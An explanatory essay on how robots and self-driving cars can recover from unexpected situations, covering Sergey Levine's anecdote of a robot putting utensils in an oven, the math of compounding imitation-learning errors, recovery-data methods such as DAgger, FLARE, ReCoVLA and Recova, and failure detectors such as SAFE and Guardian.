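# Using common sense to recover from unexpected situations in robotic manipulation and driving

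## What common sense means for a robot

In robotics, common sense is general knowledge of objects and situations that a machine can apply to cases it never met in training. People rarely notice using this kind of knowledge. They know that spoons belong in drawers and that ovens get hot, without having to learn it from their own mistakes. Robots and driverless cars that learn from examples can move skillfully and still lack such knowledge, or have it and fail to use it. This becomes apparent when a drawer jams or emergency vehicles block a road, and the machine has to do something that none of its examples covered.

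Sergey Levine, a UC Berkeley professor and co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, described a small example of this in 2026 on the podcast The Peterman Pod (transcribed in The Peterman Post as *Sergey Levine*). In 2025, the company was evaluating a model called π0.5 on a robot cleaning a kitchen. The robot was told to put away all the utensils, including spoons and spatulas. It went to a drawer, a likely place for silverware, but couldn't open it. It then slid over to the oven next to the drawer, opened it, and started putting the utensils inside.

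Levine thinks the robot should probably have opened the oven again and taken the spatula out. He also gave the example of a driver who comes upon a fire truck and a lot of traffic cones and has never been in that situation before. The driver may not know the best way to react, but knows enough to slow down and not drive through the cones.

### A guess made before the mistake

The year before, Levine had defined common sense as the ability to make "inferences about what might happen that are reasonable guesses", without first having to experience the mistake and learn from it. He gave this definition to Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, using the example of a sign that warns of a slippery floor. A vision-language model (VLM), which is trained on web images and text and can answer questions about images, will give a sensible answer if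 asked what could happen to a person walking over that floor. Levine said that no autonomous car in 2009 could have answered, and that five years before the interview researchers had basically no idea how to build something that could.

This definition of common sense doesn't require expertise. Levine says these models won't supply expert behavior, and the driver at the fire truck isn't an expert either. Slowing down makes sense under most explanations of the scene, whether the truck is there for a fire or a crash.

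Such guesses are valuable when learning from mistakes would be dangerous. A child can wash dishes unsupervised, because a broken plate does little harm and the child learns from it, but parents don't let a teenager learn to drive alone. Levine draws the same distinction between driving and manipulation, which is work a robot does on objects with its arms and grippers. In much manipulation, a robot can make a mistake, correct it and do better next time. A mistake on the road may hurt someone, so the car has to rely on guesses instead of learning from such mistakes.

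The 2025 definition covers only part of the oven problem. A robot could guess what might happen if somebody turned the oven on, and so predict that plastic spatulas would melt. Metal spoons in a cold oven break no physical law, but they are in the wrong place because the people who live there will look for them in a drawer. Levine's later remark that putting a spatula in an oven is not what one does "semantically" also involves knowing what things are for and what an instruction was meant to achieve. Common sense here has to include this knowledge as well as the ability to predict what might happen.

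The robot may also have had some common sense. An oven has a door and an inside, and things put there are off the counter and out of sight. Levine called it "like a container" and compared the robot to a child told to tidy up. A machine with no general knowledge might have kept tugging at the drawer or dropped the spatula. Levine said something similar happened with language models, whose mistakes began to make sense once the models got good enough.

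This is only one anecdote, though, and Levine did not explain why the model chose the oven. It may have represented the oven as a place to store things, or it may equally have reached for the nearest handle that moved. Behavior that looks like common sense can have a simpler origin. For example, a laundry robot pulled two shirts from a hamper and put one back, and Levine says one can trace that move to some piece of its training data.

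Levine only later came to think that robots need broad knowledge from outside their own experience. In earlier work at Google, he and colleagues filled a conference room with robot arms and had them grasp objects, expecting millions of attempts to teach general grasping strategies. This mostly worked, but the project stalled because being able to pick up anything was a poor basis for learning more complex skills. He now partly blames the robots' lack of prior knowledge, and compares their position to that of a person assembling IKEA furniture who has never encountered furniture and so can't tell what the result should look like.

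### From a sentence to a movement

A policy is the learned model that controls a robot or a car by turning what the machine senses, along with any instruction, into actions. For Physical Intelligence's robots, the input is a set of camera images and a sentence such as "clean up the kitchen". Levine told Heater (2026), in *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI*, that the output is a list of about 38 numbers, enough for the most complicated robot the company has controlled. If a robot has fewer joints, the unused numbers are set to zero.

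A common way to train a policy is imitation learning, in which people steer the robot through a task and the model learns to copy their recorded actions. The situations in the training data, and how often each occurs, make up the training distribution. A policy can perform very well within that distribution, but a jammed drawer beside an oven is probably rare in it or missing from it. Engineers use the term "long tail" for the enormous number of situations like this, which are individually rare but common when taken together. Levine gave Heater the example of a robot that makes a reasonable peanut butter sandwich nine times out of ten and drops the tenth on the floor. Starting over is then not enough, because somebody has to clean up, perhaps with a mop, and mopping isn't part of making a sandwich. *π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence's announcement of the model, identifies the biggest challenge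 in robotics as generalization, the ability to do even a simple task correctly in a new setting, rather than agility or dexterity.

One way to give a policy knowledge that its demonstrations don't contain is to start with a VLM and train it further to output robot or vehicle actions, which makes it a vision-language-action model (VLA). Google's RT-2, announced in July 2023, was an early VLA, and Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, calls it the field's "GPT-3 moment". π0.5 and the same company's newer π0.7 are also VLAs. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026), π0.7 folded clothes on industrial arms without any folding demonstrations on those arms. *π0.5* describes training the older model on a mix that includes data from multiple robots and from the web. Some examples combine images and language commands with a prediction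 of the next subtask and with low-level actions.

That subtask prediction is important for recovery. Told to clean the kitchen, a model of this type can first write out a next step in words, such as picking up a plate and putting it in the dishwasher, and only then produce the movement. The high-level policy is the slower model that decides what to do next and issues commands. The low-level policy is the faster one that turns a command and the camera images into movement. These are two separate networks in some robots and two stages of one network in others. Levine described the single-network design to Patel as a VLM that works through intermediate text and then passes the result to an "action expert", a module that generates smooth, rapid motion.

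In the kitchen, the high-level policy takes the instruction "put away all the utensils" and a picture of the counter, and should output something like "open the drawer." The low-level policy takes "open the drawer" and a stream of images and sends numbers to the arm. Cars have the same division in principle. "Slow down and keep clear of the cones" is a high-level decision, which the low-level policy has to turn into steering and braking.

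### Movements that fail and movements that make no sense

An execution error is a movement that fails physically, such as when the gripper closes on air or the drawer doesn't open. A semantic error is a movement that succeeds physically but makes no sense for the task, such as when the robot laid a spatula in the oven.

The two call for different help, and Physical Intelligence treats them differently in training. If the robot has made the wrong decision, Levine told Heater, a person can correct it in words, for example by saying that in this kitchen the plate goes in the drying rack, not the dishwasher. A spoken hint is of little use for a low-level physical failure, such as a gripper that keeps slipping, so someone has to take over the controls and demonstrate the right movement.

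In driving, a car that brakes too late and overshoots a stop line has made an execution error. Driving between the cones into a closed lane is a semantic error, even if the car steers smoothly.

Real incidents mix execution and semantic errors, as the oven example shows. The robot first made an execution error at the drawer, then stopped pulling and went to the oven instead. Going to the oven was a kind of attempted recovery, but it was also the semantic error. Recovery here means returning from an error to a state from which the robot can finish the task properly, and the robot didn't do that when it left the oven full and the counter empty.

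The balance between the two kinds of error has been changing. Levine said in May 2026 that when the company started, its biggest challenge was getting basic motor skills to work at all reliably. Two years later, it had very good motor skills for many tasks, and the difficulty had shifted toward making the right decisions over a long job.

### Four steps, starting from a closed oven

Recovery from an error, such as utensils shut in the oven, can be divided into four steps: noticing the error, choosing a correction, carrying it out and checking the result. A robot can fail at any of these steps while being good at the others.

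A spatula left in an oven is harder for the robot to recognize as a problem than a drawer that won't open. With the drawer, the arm pulls and the camera image doesn't change. With the oven, the door opened, the gripper let go at the right moment, and the counter is now clear, which is roughly how success would look through the camera. To recognize the mistake, the robot has to know what an oven is for, what heat does to plastic, and where people expect to find a spoon. It also needs some record that the utensils are in the oven, because the closed door hides them. Patel remarked in 2025 that the company's model seemed to have only about a second of context, and Levine agreed that more memory would improve it.

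To correct the mistake, Levine suggests opening the oven and taking the spatula out. That undoes the damage, but the drawer is still jammed. If the robot then simply went back to the original instruction, it could try the drawer, fail, and use the oven again. A sensible correction therefore also has to account for the jam. The robot might look for whatever is blocking the drawer, or leave the utensils in a tidy pile on the counter and tell someone. To choose, it needs to know which places are harmless, which actions it can undo, and what the person who gave the instruction would accept. As with the fire truck, it doesn't need the best answer. A pile on the counter isn't what anybody asked for, but the utensils won't melt there and are easy to find.

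Carrying out the correction takes a different kind of knowledge, much of which nobody could write down. The arm has to pull down a hinged door, reach over it without leaning on it, and grasp a thin handle lying across the bars of a rack. The robot also needs to know if the oven is warm. Kitchen demonstrations probably include few examples of fetching spatulas from ovens, so the low-level policy may not have been trained on anything similar. The arm could then fail even with the right command, and a semantic error would have led to an execution error.

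To check the result, the robot compares the kitchen with what the instruction was meant to achieve. It has to look into the oven again, account for each utensil it put there, and confirm that whatever it did instead has worked. This requires knowing what the finished state should look like and reliably remembering its own actions. A written memory helps only if it is accurate. In a later dishwashing experiment, a robot with a written memory counted a plate it had dropped on the floor as clean. The robot also uses the check to decide whether to return to the original task or repeat the four steps.

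Driving involves the same steps but allows less time for them. A robot can stand in front of an oven for a minute while a slow model generates a plan, but a car approaching cones has to choose what to do before it reaches them. Some driving errors also can't be corrected afterward.

### The part that Levine calls unsolved

Levine describes the link from knowledge to behavior as still missing, but he does not say that machines lack the knowledge. He said of the spatula that the robot "knows that this is not the thing you do", and his slippery-floor example relies on VLMs already giving reasonable answers. He didn't report whether π0.5 itself would have said, if asked, that spatulas don't belong in ovens. Asked on The Peterman Pod for milestones toward useful home robots, he said a major one would be a concrete, practically useful demonstration that common sense can transfer to a robot and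 make it robust enough to recover from situations it had no chance to practice. A few months earlier, he had told Heater that robustness and speed were both hard to achieve, and that common sense was especially hard.

In one of the company's demonstrations, a robot made espresso for 13 hours. A few times it spilled the coffee grounds, fetched a cloth and wiped them up. The robot did the wiping itself, but a person who was updating its instructions roughly every five minutes had told it to clean up the machine. Levine said that the company could in principle automate this person's role, and that it was now spending a lot of effort on a better high-level policy to do so.

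## What a robot can learn from demonstrations, failures and practice

A robot could deal with a jammed drawer without common sense if someone had shown it how. Most recent work on recovery takes some version of this approach. Researchers collect examples of failures and of how to correct them, then train on both.

Ordinary demonstrations contain few mistakes, such as dropped spoons, because the person steering the robot tries to do the task well. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), which announced a model trained partly on the robot's own attempts, describes how small mistakes can then grow. If the policy puts the gripper in slightly the wrong spot, the scene no longer quite matches the training data, and a bigger mistake becomes more likely. One of the company's robots picked up a portafilter, the handled basket that holds ground coffee, at the wrong angle, but the problem only appeared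 later, when the robot struggled to fit it into the espresso machine.

### How small errors add up

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the result and builds on it.

Take a task of T steps, where each step costs between 0 (all is well) and 1 (as bad as it gets). Suppose that in the situations the demonstrators visited, the policy picks a different action from theirs with an average probability of ε per step. Until its first error, the policy is in the same kinds of situations as the demonstrators, so the chance that the first error falls on a particular step can't exceed the error rate for that step. Over the whole task, those chances add up to at most εT. After an error, the training data no longer guarantee anything. In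 the worst case the policy pays the full cost on every remaining step, and there are at most T of those. So:

extra cost compared with the demonstrator ≤ εT × T = εT²

On some problems, the extra loss really does grow with the square of the task's length. A policy that works well enough on a short task can therefore be useless on a long one, even though its error rate per step is the same.

Suppose a robot has a 0.1% chance at each step of leaving the situations it knows, and cannot get back once it does. Over 1,000 steps, it has a 37% chance of never leaving them. But if it leaves early, it stays off course for the rest of the run, so on average it spends about 368 steps off course. On a 100-step task, the average would be only about five, so making the task ten times longer increases the expected time off course more than seventyfold.

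Now suppose the robot can get back on course in 20 steps on average. It still strays at the same rate while it is on course, but it spends only about 20 of the 1,000 steps off course. Even a clumsy recovery that takes 200 steps lowers that figure to about 139. In this example, that helps more than halving the error rate of a robot that can't recover, which lowers the figure only to about 213.

Counting errors works when a policy chooses between a few discrete actions. A robot arm moves continuously and never matches a demonstrator's movement exactly, so it matters more whether small deviations shrink or grow. Suppose that each step multiplies the arm's existing deviation by some factor and adds 1 millimeter of new error. If the factor is 0.9, because the policy steers back toward the right path, the deviation levels off at 10 millimeters. If the factor is 1, the deviation reaches 100 millimeters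 after 100 steps, and if it is 1.05, about 2.6 meters. The factor depends partly on physics and partly on what the policy does when the arm is slightly off the path. Clean demonstrations provide little information about how to correct deviations, because the demonstrators were rarely off the path.

### Asking the expert about the policy's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). An expert demonstrates the task, and a policy learns to copy the demonstrations. The policy then runs, and for each state it reaches, the expert supplies the action the policy should have taken. These labeled states join the original demonstrations in the dataset, a new policy trains on all of it, and the cycle repeats. With each round, the dataset includes more of the situations that the policy encounters.

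This improves the guarantee. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. If the policy has an error rate of ε in the states it reaches, the extra cost over a task of T steps is at most uεT. DAgger finds a policy that comes close to this bound after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. If the expert can always get back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows in proportion to the length of the task. With the numbers used above, if each error adds at most 20 steps, the bound is 20 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 20 extra steps.

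But u can be as large as T when even an expert can't correct a mistake, and then the old bound still applies. Putting metal spoons in a cold oven has a small u because anyone can take them out again, while putting plastic spatulas in a hot oven has a large u because the damage can't be undone. So recovery data help only with errors that can still be corrected, and the robot has to avoid the others.

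DAgger is awkward to use with people because they find it hard to say what they would do with an arm they aren't controlling. Robotics labs often use a variant in which an operator watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) use this variant in *π∗0.6*, the paper behind the company's announcement, but don't expect it to fix everything. Taking over disrupts the run, even expert operators vary in quality, and their corrections do little for subtler matters such as overall speed.

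An operator can correct only the errors that happen while someone is watching, and the rarest may not happen for months. Several groups have therefore started to produce failures on purpose.

### Manufacturing failures

*FailSafe* (Lin, Duan and colleagues, 2025) generates both failures and corrections in a simulator, where a conventional planner completes a task by moving a robot arm through a series of set poses. The system shifts or rotates one of these poses, or freezes the arm for a while, and keeps the run only if the whole task then fails. It next looks for a movement that would take the arm from a point on the failed path to a point on the successful one. It replays the run with this correction inserted and keeps the failure and its correction only if the task now succeeds.

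For three tasks with cubes (picking, pushing and stacking), this produced about 131,000 pairs of failures and corrections. Lin and colleagues added about 56,000 examples without failures and trained a VLM on all of them. When the robot runs, the VLM takes over from the VLA every ten steps, predicts whether a failure is coming, and outputs a corrective movement if so. Average success rose from 14.7% to 37.3% for OpenVLA, a fairly weak policy on these tasks, and from 90.7% to 98.7% for a stronger, related policy. With objects that were new to the VLM, including a sphere and a charger, the stronger policy's success rate rose from 53.3% to 70.7%. The VLM also helped on a robot arm it had not been trained on.

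Lin and colleagues also tested general-purpose VLMs without this training on the same task. GPT-4o, now well behind newer models, could tell failures from successes 70% of the time. But the corrections it proposed were almost unrelated to the right direction of movement. Their cosine similarity to the true corrections averaged 0.01, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The model trained on FailSafe's data scored 0.65. This is a small example of the gap Levine described between knowing that something is wrong and being able to act on it.

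All of these failures are execution errors in simulation, with the arm a few centimeters off, tilted or stuck. The dataset has no failures like stacking the cube neatly in the wrong place. Checking for success is also easy because the simulator reports whether the task succeeded.

In *FLARE*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) separate errors that a robot can fix by trying again from those that have changed the scene. To handle the first kind, they add segments to the demonstrations, at the start and between subtasks, that knock the arm off its path by as much as 45 degrees and half a meter and then bring it back, without moving the objects. The policy learns to return the arm from an odd position and carry on, which keeps small deviations from growing. It can "retry" in this way without a separate system to trigger it.

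If the robot has knocked over a coffee pod, however, returning the arm to its path won't help. The robot instead uses a "reset" skill, which puts one object back into a state from which the task can continue. A large VLM analyzes videos of failed runs to identify which objects need such a skill. People then demonstrate each skill 20 times, and software expands these to 500 examples, again by knocking the arm off course. The main tasks start from only ten demonstrations each. When the robot runs, a VLM chooses between the task policy and the reset skills based on the scene. In one assembly task, the robot set a T-shaped block badly into its slot, lifted it out, laid it aside and then completed the assembly.

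The supplement to *FLARE* includes the instructions for analyzing the videos, which contain some of the common sense. To free a coffee capsule stuck under the closed lid of a machine, the robot must first open the lid. The researchers included this rule in the instructions, with the capsule as the example, and labeled it very important. They also excluded what the robot couldn't fix, such as a toppled coffee machine that is too big for the gripper or an object that has fallen on the floor.

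### Choosing what to reward

People still have to demonstrate FLARE's reset skills. *ReCoVLA* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces these demonstrations with reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward. Choosing the reward is difficult. A robot rewarded only for finishing the whole task may almost never receive a reward, but if it is rewarded for everything related to the task at once, the goals can conflict.

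One method leaves the original vision-language-action model (VLA) unchanged and trains small extra policies that add corrections to its movements. First, the VLA attempts each task in simulation, and a vision-language model (VLM) analyzes the failed runs. For each kind of failure, the VLM identifies what went wrong and which objects matter, then selects the rewards that apply from a short list. The list covers moving closer to an object, grasping it, bringing it nearer its target, and closing a lid or door. Ordinary software turns the VLM's answer into a reward and adds conditions on the order of steps. For example, the robot gets no reward for moving a vegetable toward the right dish until it has grasped the vegetable. The VLM never controls the arm or sets the size of a reward.

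Each kind of failure has its own small policy, which is trained in simulation and transferred directly to the real robot. While the robot operates, a VLM compares five camera images taken 15 seconds apart. If it detects a known failure with enough confidence, the matching policy switches on.

Average success rose from 26.7% to 61.7% on three real tasks (sorting vegetables, throwing away soda cans and packing a toolbox) and from 36.7% to 66.7% in simulation. Removing the conditions about order lowered the simulated figure to 48.3%, and keeping every task-related reward active lowered it to 40%. Each task had only 20 trials per method, so the gap between 48.3% and 66.7% is about two standard errors. The evidence for the overall improvement on the real robot is much stronger.

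The fuller version of *ReCoVLA* also reports tests that replaced pumpkins with tomatoes, cans with taller ones, and a cable with tape. The success rate fell to 10% without recovery but was 53.3% with it. On a different simulated robot, an attempt to open a door failed because the robot had a stick of wood in each hand. Using the learned recovery, the robot dropped one stick, opened the door and continued. A person might well do the same, but the robot learned this behavior by training on that particular failure.

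ReCoVLA also deals with something close to a semantic error. In the vegetable task, the robot sometimes puts broccoli into the wrong container and has to pick it up again and move it. The system can find this mistake by comparing the scene with the instruction, which specifies which container each vegetable belongs in. The kitchen robot, by contrast, had to know without being told that spoons don't belong in ovens.

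### Letting an agent invent the recoveries

*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) gives more of the work to a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs and revises them when they fail. The agent first uses recordings of a real workstation to build a simulated copy, or "digital twin", and adjusts it until a replayed recording matches the real camera footage. It then attempts the task in the simulation. When an attempt fails, the agent diagnoses the problem, gives the remedy a short name such as "push the stuck ring down", and writes and tests a program that carries it out.

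Two policies learn from the successful runs. A task policy performs the task, and a recovery policy follows one of the short instructions to restore the scene. Because the recovery instruction doesn't mention the task, the robot can reuse a skill in any task where the same failure occurs. Some skills correct a problem, such as by standing up a fallen object. Others prepare for the next step or change the approach, such as by opening an oven from another direction.

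On the real robots, a VLM monitors the task policy and triggers a recovery when it detects a problem. After the recovery, it checks that the scene is workable before the task policy tries again. If no known skill applies, or the recovery fails, a person takes over and the system records what they do as a new demonstration. The system then retrains the task policy with the new task demonstrations and the recovery policy with the new recovery demonstrations. This is DAgger with a human who steps in only when needed, so one operator can look after four workstations.

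The four real tasks were packing a pencil box, stacking rings, drawing mahjong tiles and discarding them. The agent had developed 25 recovery skills for these tasks in simulation. The initial task policy succeeded in 23.8% of trials. After training on data from the real robots, it succeeded in 77.5%, and in 87.5% with the recovery skills switched on.

Most of the gain thus came before any recovery skill was used in the tests. With 80 trials per condition, the increase from 23.8% to 77.5% is too large to be chance. The last 10 points are eight more successes, which could still be partly luck. These extra successes were spread over all four tasks, though, with the largest gains for the rings and the pencil box, where one misplaced piece blocks every later step. Success rates like these don't show whether a policy recovers well or just fails less often, which is why benchmarks such as LIBERO-Recover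 test recovery from failed executions.

Liu and colleagues also report that human takeovers on one task fell over four rounds of data collection, from seven of eight episodes (87.5%) in the first round to none of seven in the last. This is encouraging, but a robot that needed help in one episode in ten would have about an even chance of getting through seven without any. In a later 14-minute session on four stations, a person was in control for 11% of the combined time.

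### Practice, and who gave the orders

Human corrections show a robot what to do after a mistake, but a robot can also learn from attempts that nobody corrected. Simply copying those attempts would teach it to repeat its mistakes, so Recap, the algorithm Amin and colleagues used to train π∗0.6, has to distinguish the good parts of an attempt from the bad.

It gets this from a second model, called a value function, which estimates from the scene how many steps remain until the task is done. People label each attempt as a success or a failure. Each step subtracts one point and a failure subtracts many, so the value function learns to give low values to scenes that usually lead to failure. If the value drops after a movement, the movement was probably a mistake, even if the failure comes much later. The algorithm can therefore trace the trouble with the espresso machine back to a bad grip on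 the portafilter.

Recap trains the policy on both good and bad movements, with a label for each movement as an extra input. The label is positive if the movement improved the expected outcome by more than a set threshold, and human corrections are always labeled positive. When the robot runs, the label is fixed at positive to request only the better kind of movement. Recova, by contrast, excludes failed attempts from training.

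For folding T-shirts and shorts, the team collected two rounds of 300 attempts on four robots, without human corrections, and successful folds per hour rose by half. Box assembly took more data, with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with human interventions in each round. Output fell after the first round, then rose to twice the starting level after the second. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a shirt with its collar facing up, from a starting position that often led the earlier policy to get this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time.

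The espresso results are also evidence about compounding errors. The robot had 200 seconds to make a double shot and received 50 commands per second, so one drink could take up to 10,000 steps. If it had a 0.1% chance of going off course at each step and could never recover, fewer than one run in 10,000 of that length would succeed. The trained robot succeeded more than 90% of the time, so it must go off course far less often than that, recover many times per drink, or probably both.

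In the 13-hour espresso run, a person ordered the clean-ups. Wiping wasn't new to the robot, since Amin and colleagues list cleaning the machine with a towel among the things their café policy can do. The robot could also break an order such as "make me an espresso" into smaller steps by itself. But according to Levine in The Peterman Post, the commands were supposed to be like a customer's order, "except then you also have to tell it" to clean up before the next drink. The run is therefore good evidence that a robot can carry out a practiced correction after hours of work, but it doesn't test whether the robot would have decided to make one without being told.

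People also judged whether each attempt in these experiments had succeeded, and reset the scene between attempts. Amin and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe their robot's way of discovering new solutions as relatively naive. It relies on random variation in the policy and on human interventions. Random variation may well produce a better grip on a portafilter, but it is much less likely to lead the robot to look for whatever is blocking a drawer, because that takes a long series of movements with no reward until the end.

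### Two shirts

Levine told The Peterman Post that when two shirts came out of the hamper together, he thought the laundry robot's attempt was over. Instead, the robot separated them, put one back and carried on. He doubts that anyone watching expected this, and said it looked like the common sense one expects of people. He traces the behavior to the robot's training data.

A box-assembling robot in a factory makes the same correction. Physical Intelligence reports that when flattened cardboard boxes stick together, as they sometimes do, its robot picks up several and has to put the extra ones back. Sticking boxes are plainly an edge case of a task that the robot had practiced many times.

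The move is still useful even though it came from training data. The robot had to recognize the situation and adapt the movement to two particular shirts in a particular tangle, and people also learn many of their corrections from others. But watching a robot recover isn't enough to tell whether it used general knowledge or a remembered example. A researcher also has to know what was in the training data, which is hard to establish for a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Levine could look for the source because he had access to the data, unlike people who only see a video of the robot.

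### Whether enough data would do

One view is that this distinction will stop mattering once the data are varied enough, because almost every new situation will then resemble something in them and the robot won't have to reason explicitly about what to do. Levine partly agrees. He told The Peterman Post that even a company building a warehouse robot is better off with data from many kinds of tasks, including putting away silverware in kitchens, because the robot will then handle unusual cases in the warehouse better.

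There is evidence for this. FailSafe's VLM helped with objects it had never trained on, and the paper suggests that this is because failures in different tasks follow common patterns. ReCoVLA's small policies coped with tomatoes in place of pumpkins. There may also be far fewer kinds of correction than kinds of failure. Many different accidents can leave a cup on its side, and standing it up again fixes all of them. Weave, a robot maker that works with Physical Intelligence, reports that adding its own data to the training of π0.6 cut missed grasps by 42% and human interventions by 50%. This result is less relevant because it shows the value of data from the robots in question rather than the value of variety.

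The opposing view is that no dataset can cover the long tail. Suppose there are 1,000 unusual situations, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of occurring in any given run. The robot will meet at least one of them in about one run out of ten. Now suppose it needs 20 examples of each, the number that people demonstrated for each of FLARE's reset skills. Waiting for one particular situation to occur 20 times would take about 200,000 runs on average, or almost two years of nonstop work for one robot at five minutes per run. A fleet could do it in days while also collecting examples of the other situations. But the next thousand situations may be ten times rarer, and somebody has to supply a good correction for each one.

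Simulation avoids the waiting, but only for failures that someone thought of or that happened in the simulator. *FLARE* acknowledges that its fixed library of recovery skills limits the system when a failure is unfamiliar or needs several unusual steps, and suggests having a VLM work out new recoveries on the spot. *ReCoVLA* can't train a new corrective policy during a run. If the failure isn't in its catalog, the original policy continues even though it has just failed, whereas Recova calls a person.

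Three of these systems also rely on a general model to produce or organize their recovery data. In FLARE and ReCoVLA, a VLM identifies what went wrong in failed runs, and in Recova an agent works out the remedy and tests it. Most of the reasoning happens before the robot needs it, and the robot later carries out the result as a trained response, which lets it react quickly. More data and more reasoning can work together, since a model with good general knowledge can foresee failures that nobody has recorded. A failure the model didn't foresee still has to happen at least once before the robot has a response ready.

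The case for using more data to correct execution errors is strong, because the corrections are similar across tasks, a simulator can check them, and the improvements hold up with unfamiliar objects. There is much less evidence for semantic errors, because in these experiments either the instruction or a person defined what counted as wrong. A policy that has taken enough things out of enough cupboards could probably take a spatula out of an oven without a demonstration, but none of these experiments tested whether the robot would recognize, without being told, that the spatula shouldn't be there.

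## Noticing that something has gone wrong

A robot can't correct an error until it, or someone watching it, notices the error. There are two main kinds of failure detector. A statistical detector monitors the activations inside the policy's network, the policy's uncertainty about its next action, or how well its successive plans agree. A semantic detector uses a VLM to assess from camera images whether the task is going as intended. Statistical detectors are fast but have no explicit representation of general knowledge, such as what a kitchen is for. Semantic detectors can use that knowledge, but they are slower and often misinterpret the images.

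### Signs of failure inside the policy

When a VLA processes an image and an instruction, its network produces long lists of numbers, called features, from which it computes the next movement. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) recorded these features while VLAs attempted various tasks. For one VLA in simulation, the features from failed runs clustered in a separate region, even across different tasks. In one run, the robot did well until it dropped a pot, and its features then moved into that region.

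To turn this into an alarm, the researchers first run the policy on several tasks and label each run as a success or a failure, without marking when a failed run went wrong. They then train a small network, with one or two layers, to convert the features into a failure score. Training raises the score throughout failed runs and lowers it throughout successful ones. In one version, the network gives each moment a value between 0 and 1, and the score is the running total.

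Because this score is a running total, it also rises in runs that go well, and a fixed threshold would eventually flag any long task. Gu and colleagues therefore use a threshold that changes over time, which they calibrate with a method called functional conformal prediction. They take successful runs that the network didn't train on and find the average score at each moment. They then add a margin, just wide enough that only a chosen share of these runs, α, ever crosses the line:

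alarm at time t if score(t) > average(t) + margin(t)

With 100 calibration runs and an α of 10%, about 90 runs stay below the line from start to finish. A new successful run from the same distribution has about a 90% chance of doing the same. The 10% limit on false alarms applies to the whole run, no matter how often the detector checks the score. Each check takes less than a millisecond. If the score crosses the line, the robot stops or a person takes over.

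Gu and colleagues tested the detector on a real robot arm with 13 tasks, collecting 30 successes and 30 failures for each and keeping three tasks out of the training data. On the tasks used in training, the detector gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one about 87% of the time. On the other three, it did so only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Measures of how confident the policy was in its chosen actions did worse, and were close to guessing on the new tasks. Another method samples ten possible actions and measures how much they differ. It worked better in simulation but took 1.5 to 2.2 times as long as computing a single action, which the researchers considered too slow for a real robot.

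The limit on false alarms is also less reliable on new tasks, because the calibration runs came from other tasks. In three of five test settings, the share of successful runs that set off the alarm exceeded α. This matters for recovery because a robot most needs a detector in situations unlike those it trained on.

In the examples Gu and colleagues show, the detector catches physical failures, such as a missed grasp, a robot that freezes, or an object slipping out of the gripper. In one simulated setting, it flagged 40% of the failures after the first time step, when the robot had hardly moved. The score at that point probably reflects how hard the situation is for the robot's policy. Such a score could let a robot ask for help early, but it doesn't identify what to fix.

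### Why the oven might not set off an alarm

A statistical detector would have had a signal to detect at the jammed drawer. At the oven there may have been none, because each movement succeeded and little was likely to make the policy uncertain or change its plan from one moment to the next. A detector for unfamiliar scenes might not have helped either, because doors, handles and spoons going into containers are all common in kitchen data. The mistake was putting these particular things in that particular place.

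A detector like SAFE might catch this. A VLA starts out as a VLM, and the knowledge that spatulas don't belong in ovens may show up in its features. But the detector learns which features matter from labeled failures. To learn about ovens, it would need runs in which every movement succeeded but a person labeled the result a failure. The real-robot tasks in *SAFE*, such as closing a drawer or putting a lid on a pot, offer few chances for that kind of error.

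An alarm at the drawer would still have been useful because it would have come before the mistake. If the robot had paused there, a slower model could have evaluated other places to put the utensils.

### Asking a VLM whether the task is going well

Duan and colleagues introduced AHA, an early semantic detector, in 2024. They disturbed scripted robot movements in a simulator in a fixed set of ways, such as leaving the gripper open, and trained a VLM to detect the resulting failures and name their types. A detector trained this way has trouble with images from real cameras and with failures outside that set.

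*Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) tries to fix both problems with more varied data. The researchers started from successful demonstrations and spoiled the plan or the movement in some of them, producing a set of more than 36,000 examples balanced between successes and failures. To spoil a plan, they had a language model swap in the wrong object or destination, or used simple rules to delete a step, reorder steps or add a contradictory one. To spoil a movement, they used simulation to make the gripper miss, stay open, take the wrong object or put the right object in the wrong place.

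They couldn't do this with recordings of real robots, because the robot in the recording had succeeded. Instead, they kept the images and changed the instruction, so that the robot appeared to have done the wrong thing. In other cases, they replaced the final image with the first one, so that nothing appeared to have changed. A larger VLM also wrote a short chain of reasoning for each example, describing the images and then judging the result.

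The detector they trained on this data, Guardian, receives a subtask and the images from before and after the robot attempts it. It can also check a plan before the robot moves, using the overall instruction and one image. Pacaud and colleagues tested Guardian on three sets of real-world examples that it hadn't trained on. It judged 86% of the executions correctly on RoboFail, 77% on UR5-Fail and 85% on RoboVQA. It judged 70% of the plans correctly on RoboFail and 89% on UR5-Fail. The AHA paper reports 64% for executions on RoboFail.

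The specialized training gave Guardian less of an advantage over a general model than one might expect. GPT-4o, which is now old, scored 80%, 77% and 79% on the same three sets of executions. On RoboFail's 30 plans, it scored 67%, one correct answer fewer than Guardian. Guardian is much smaller, though, with about 8 billion parameters, and a lab can run it on its own hardware.

Across four test sets, Guardian caught 76% of failed executions and wrongly flagged 9% of successful ones. It caught 96% of the cases where nothing had happened and 89% of those where the gripper had missed. But it caught only 61% of the cases where the robot had handled the right object and left it in the wrong place or state, which is the category closest to a spatula in an oven. Pacaud and colleagues had people read Guardian's written reasoning and found that most errors began with a wrong description of the images.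 In one example, it correctly placed a pot at the right burner but missed that the pot was above it, not below.

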